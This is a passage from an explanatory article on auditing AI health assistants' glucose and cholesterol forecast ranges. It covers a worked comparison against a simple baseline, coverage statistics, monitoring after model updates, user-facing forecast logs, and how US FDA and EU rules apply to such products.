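4. Do the same for simple baselines on the same occasions. "Same as last time" uses the reading after the user's previous lunch, with a range based on earlier errors.
5. Report the results for each group of users and each horizon, such as 30 minutes, two hours and three months.

A hypothetical audit covers ten of a user's lunches. An hour after the lunch before those ten, the user's glucose reading was 150 mg/dL. Assistant A gives a range of 70 to 200 mg/dL every time, while assistant B makes a new forecast for each lunch and gives a range of ±10 mg/dL around it.

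| Lunch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, mg/dL | 142 | 168 | 131 | 155 | 190 | 147 | 176 | 125 | 160 | 204 |
| B's forecast, mg/dL | 150 | 155 | 140 | 150 | 165 | 150 | 160 | 140 | 155 | 170 |

With a 90% target, the interval score is the width plus 20 points for each mg/dL of a miss, and lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Average width, mg/dL | Average interval score |
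|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, always 70 to 200 | 90% | 130 | 138 |
| Assistant B, forecast ±10 | 50% | 20 | 126 |
| Same as last time, ±50 | 90% | 100 | 102 |
| Assistant B, forecast ±30 | 90% | 60 | 68 |

Assistant A reaches its coverage target, but its range is too wide to help the user choose lunch. Assistant B gives a narrow range that misses half the readings. Both score worse than predicting "same as last time", so a company that reported only A's coverage or only B's width would make a poor product look good.

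However, B's forecasts are useful, and wider ranges would make it the best of the four. The developer would have to use earlier lunches to choose the ±30 range, because choosing and testing it on the same ten lunches would make B look better than it is.

A real audit needs far more than ten lunches, preferably from many people. Suppose average coverage is 90%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between users. An audit of 1,000 lunches would have a margin of error of about ±2.4 points if the lunches came from 100 users, but ±5.3 if they came from ten. Treating the lunches as independent would give ±1.9 in both cases, which is too small.

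Separating the results by forecast horizon can change the conclusion about whether an assistant's ranges are wide enough. If the ranges cover 97% of readings 30 minutes ahead and 83% of readings two hours ahead, overall coverage is 90% when there are equal numbers of each. The two-hour ranges are still too narrow for someone deciding whether to drive.

For question B, the "same as last time" baseline predicts no change in LDL. In the illustrative diet trial, LDL fell by an average of 12 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 18. Predicting no change would give a root-mean-square error of √(18² + 12²), or about 22 mg/dL, while predicting the average fall would give 18. An assistant that knows only the trial's average should therefore have an error about 17% lower than the baseline's. If it does much better, the developer should check whether later results leaked into its data before concluding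 that it can predict individual responses.

### Monitoring after release

A company's first audit applies to only one version of the assistant, so the company should repeat the tests after every model update. It should then run the old and new versions side by side on the same new lunches, showing users only the old version's forecasts. If another company supplies the language model, the developer should keep using a fixed version until the new one passes.

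A running count of misses can reveal unplanned changes. Replacing the model behind GlucoAgent with a smaller one would have cut the coverage of its 90% ranges to about 83%. Suppose the company investigates whenever more than 70 of the latest 500 forecasts miss. If misses are independent, 83% coverage would trigger an investigation about 96% of the time, while 90% coverage would trigger one about 0.2% of the time. Misses will cluster when many users are ill or on holiday in the same week, so the company should adjust the limit using its own records.

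A new sensor needs a new calibration record, based at first on data from other people who use the same sensor model. The company should also record updates to the sensor's software, which can change the readings even if the hardware stays the same.

People who stop using the assistant leave gaps in the results. Suppose the company makes 1,000 three-month LDL forecasts and gets 800 blood tests back, and 720 of those fall inside the forecast range. Coverage among the returned tests is 90%. Coverage across all 1,000 forecasts would be 72% if every missing result fell outside the range and 92% if every one fell inside. The company should publish both bounds, along with any estimate that adjusts for who left.

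Users should be able to see their own record too. For each forecast, a log could show:

- the date, the question and the exact range the user saw
- the data and assumptions behind it, such as 19 earlier lunches and no walk
- the versions of the model and the sensor
- the later measurement, whether it fell inside the range, and whether the user acted on the forecast

Liu and colleagues' system is a partial model. It checks each number in a reply against the result of a database query and saves the evidence, which the user can open with a button. This can confirm a statement such as "your average last week was 142", but a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is measured. The log therefore has to add the outcome without changing the original forecast.

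The log also contains sensitive health information. Liu, in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, notes that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally covers only certain organisations, such as healthcare providers and insurers, and their business associates. It does not cover many consumer assistants. The article also calls for companies to report harmful events and for independent experts to evaluate safety after release.

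### What regulators and reporting standards require

Whether an assistant counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also says in its guidance on general wellness products that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules for low-risk ones. Under the January 2026 revision, some non-invasive wearables may estimate values such as blood pressure or glucose for wellness purposes, provided they don't claim to diagnose or treat a disease, or guide specific medical decisions.

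This policy could cover an app that encourages healthy people to walk after lunch, but it would not cover one that warns people who inject insulin about low glucose. A company can promote healthy eating as a way to help reduce the risk of heart disease, but a claim that its forecasts treat high cholesterol would be a medical one. A disclaimer doesn't guarantee that a product fits the policy if the company's advertising or the product's design suggests a medical use.

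The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, also revised in January 2026, explains a separate exemption that applies only to software supporting health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. An assistant that advises patients directly can't use this exemption, though it may still qualify as a wellness product. Neither guidance document sets a minimum coverage for personal forecasts.

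The European Union's Medical Device Regulation counts predicting disease as a medical purpose but excludes software meant for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an outside body before sale, and its manufacturer must monitor it after release.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI medical devices that need an outside assessment count as high-risk. Their makers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the system must keep logs. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. They generally don't apply to a wellness assistant that isn't a medical device, although the Act still requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with an AI.

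TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for researchers who develop or test prediction models in healthcare. Researchers following it should explain how they assessed a model's performance, including its calibration, and report results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. A company could use it to write up an outcome audit, but it is only a reporting guideline and doesn't oblige a company to carry out an audit or publish the results.
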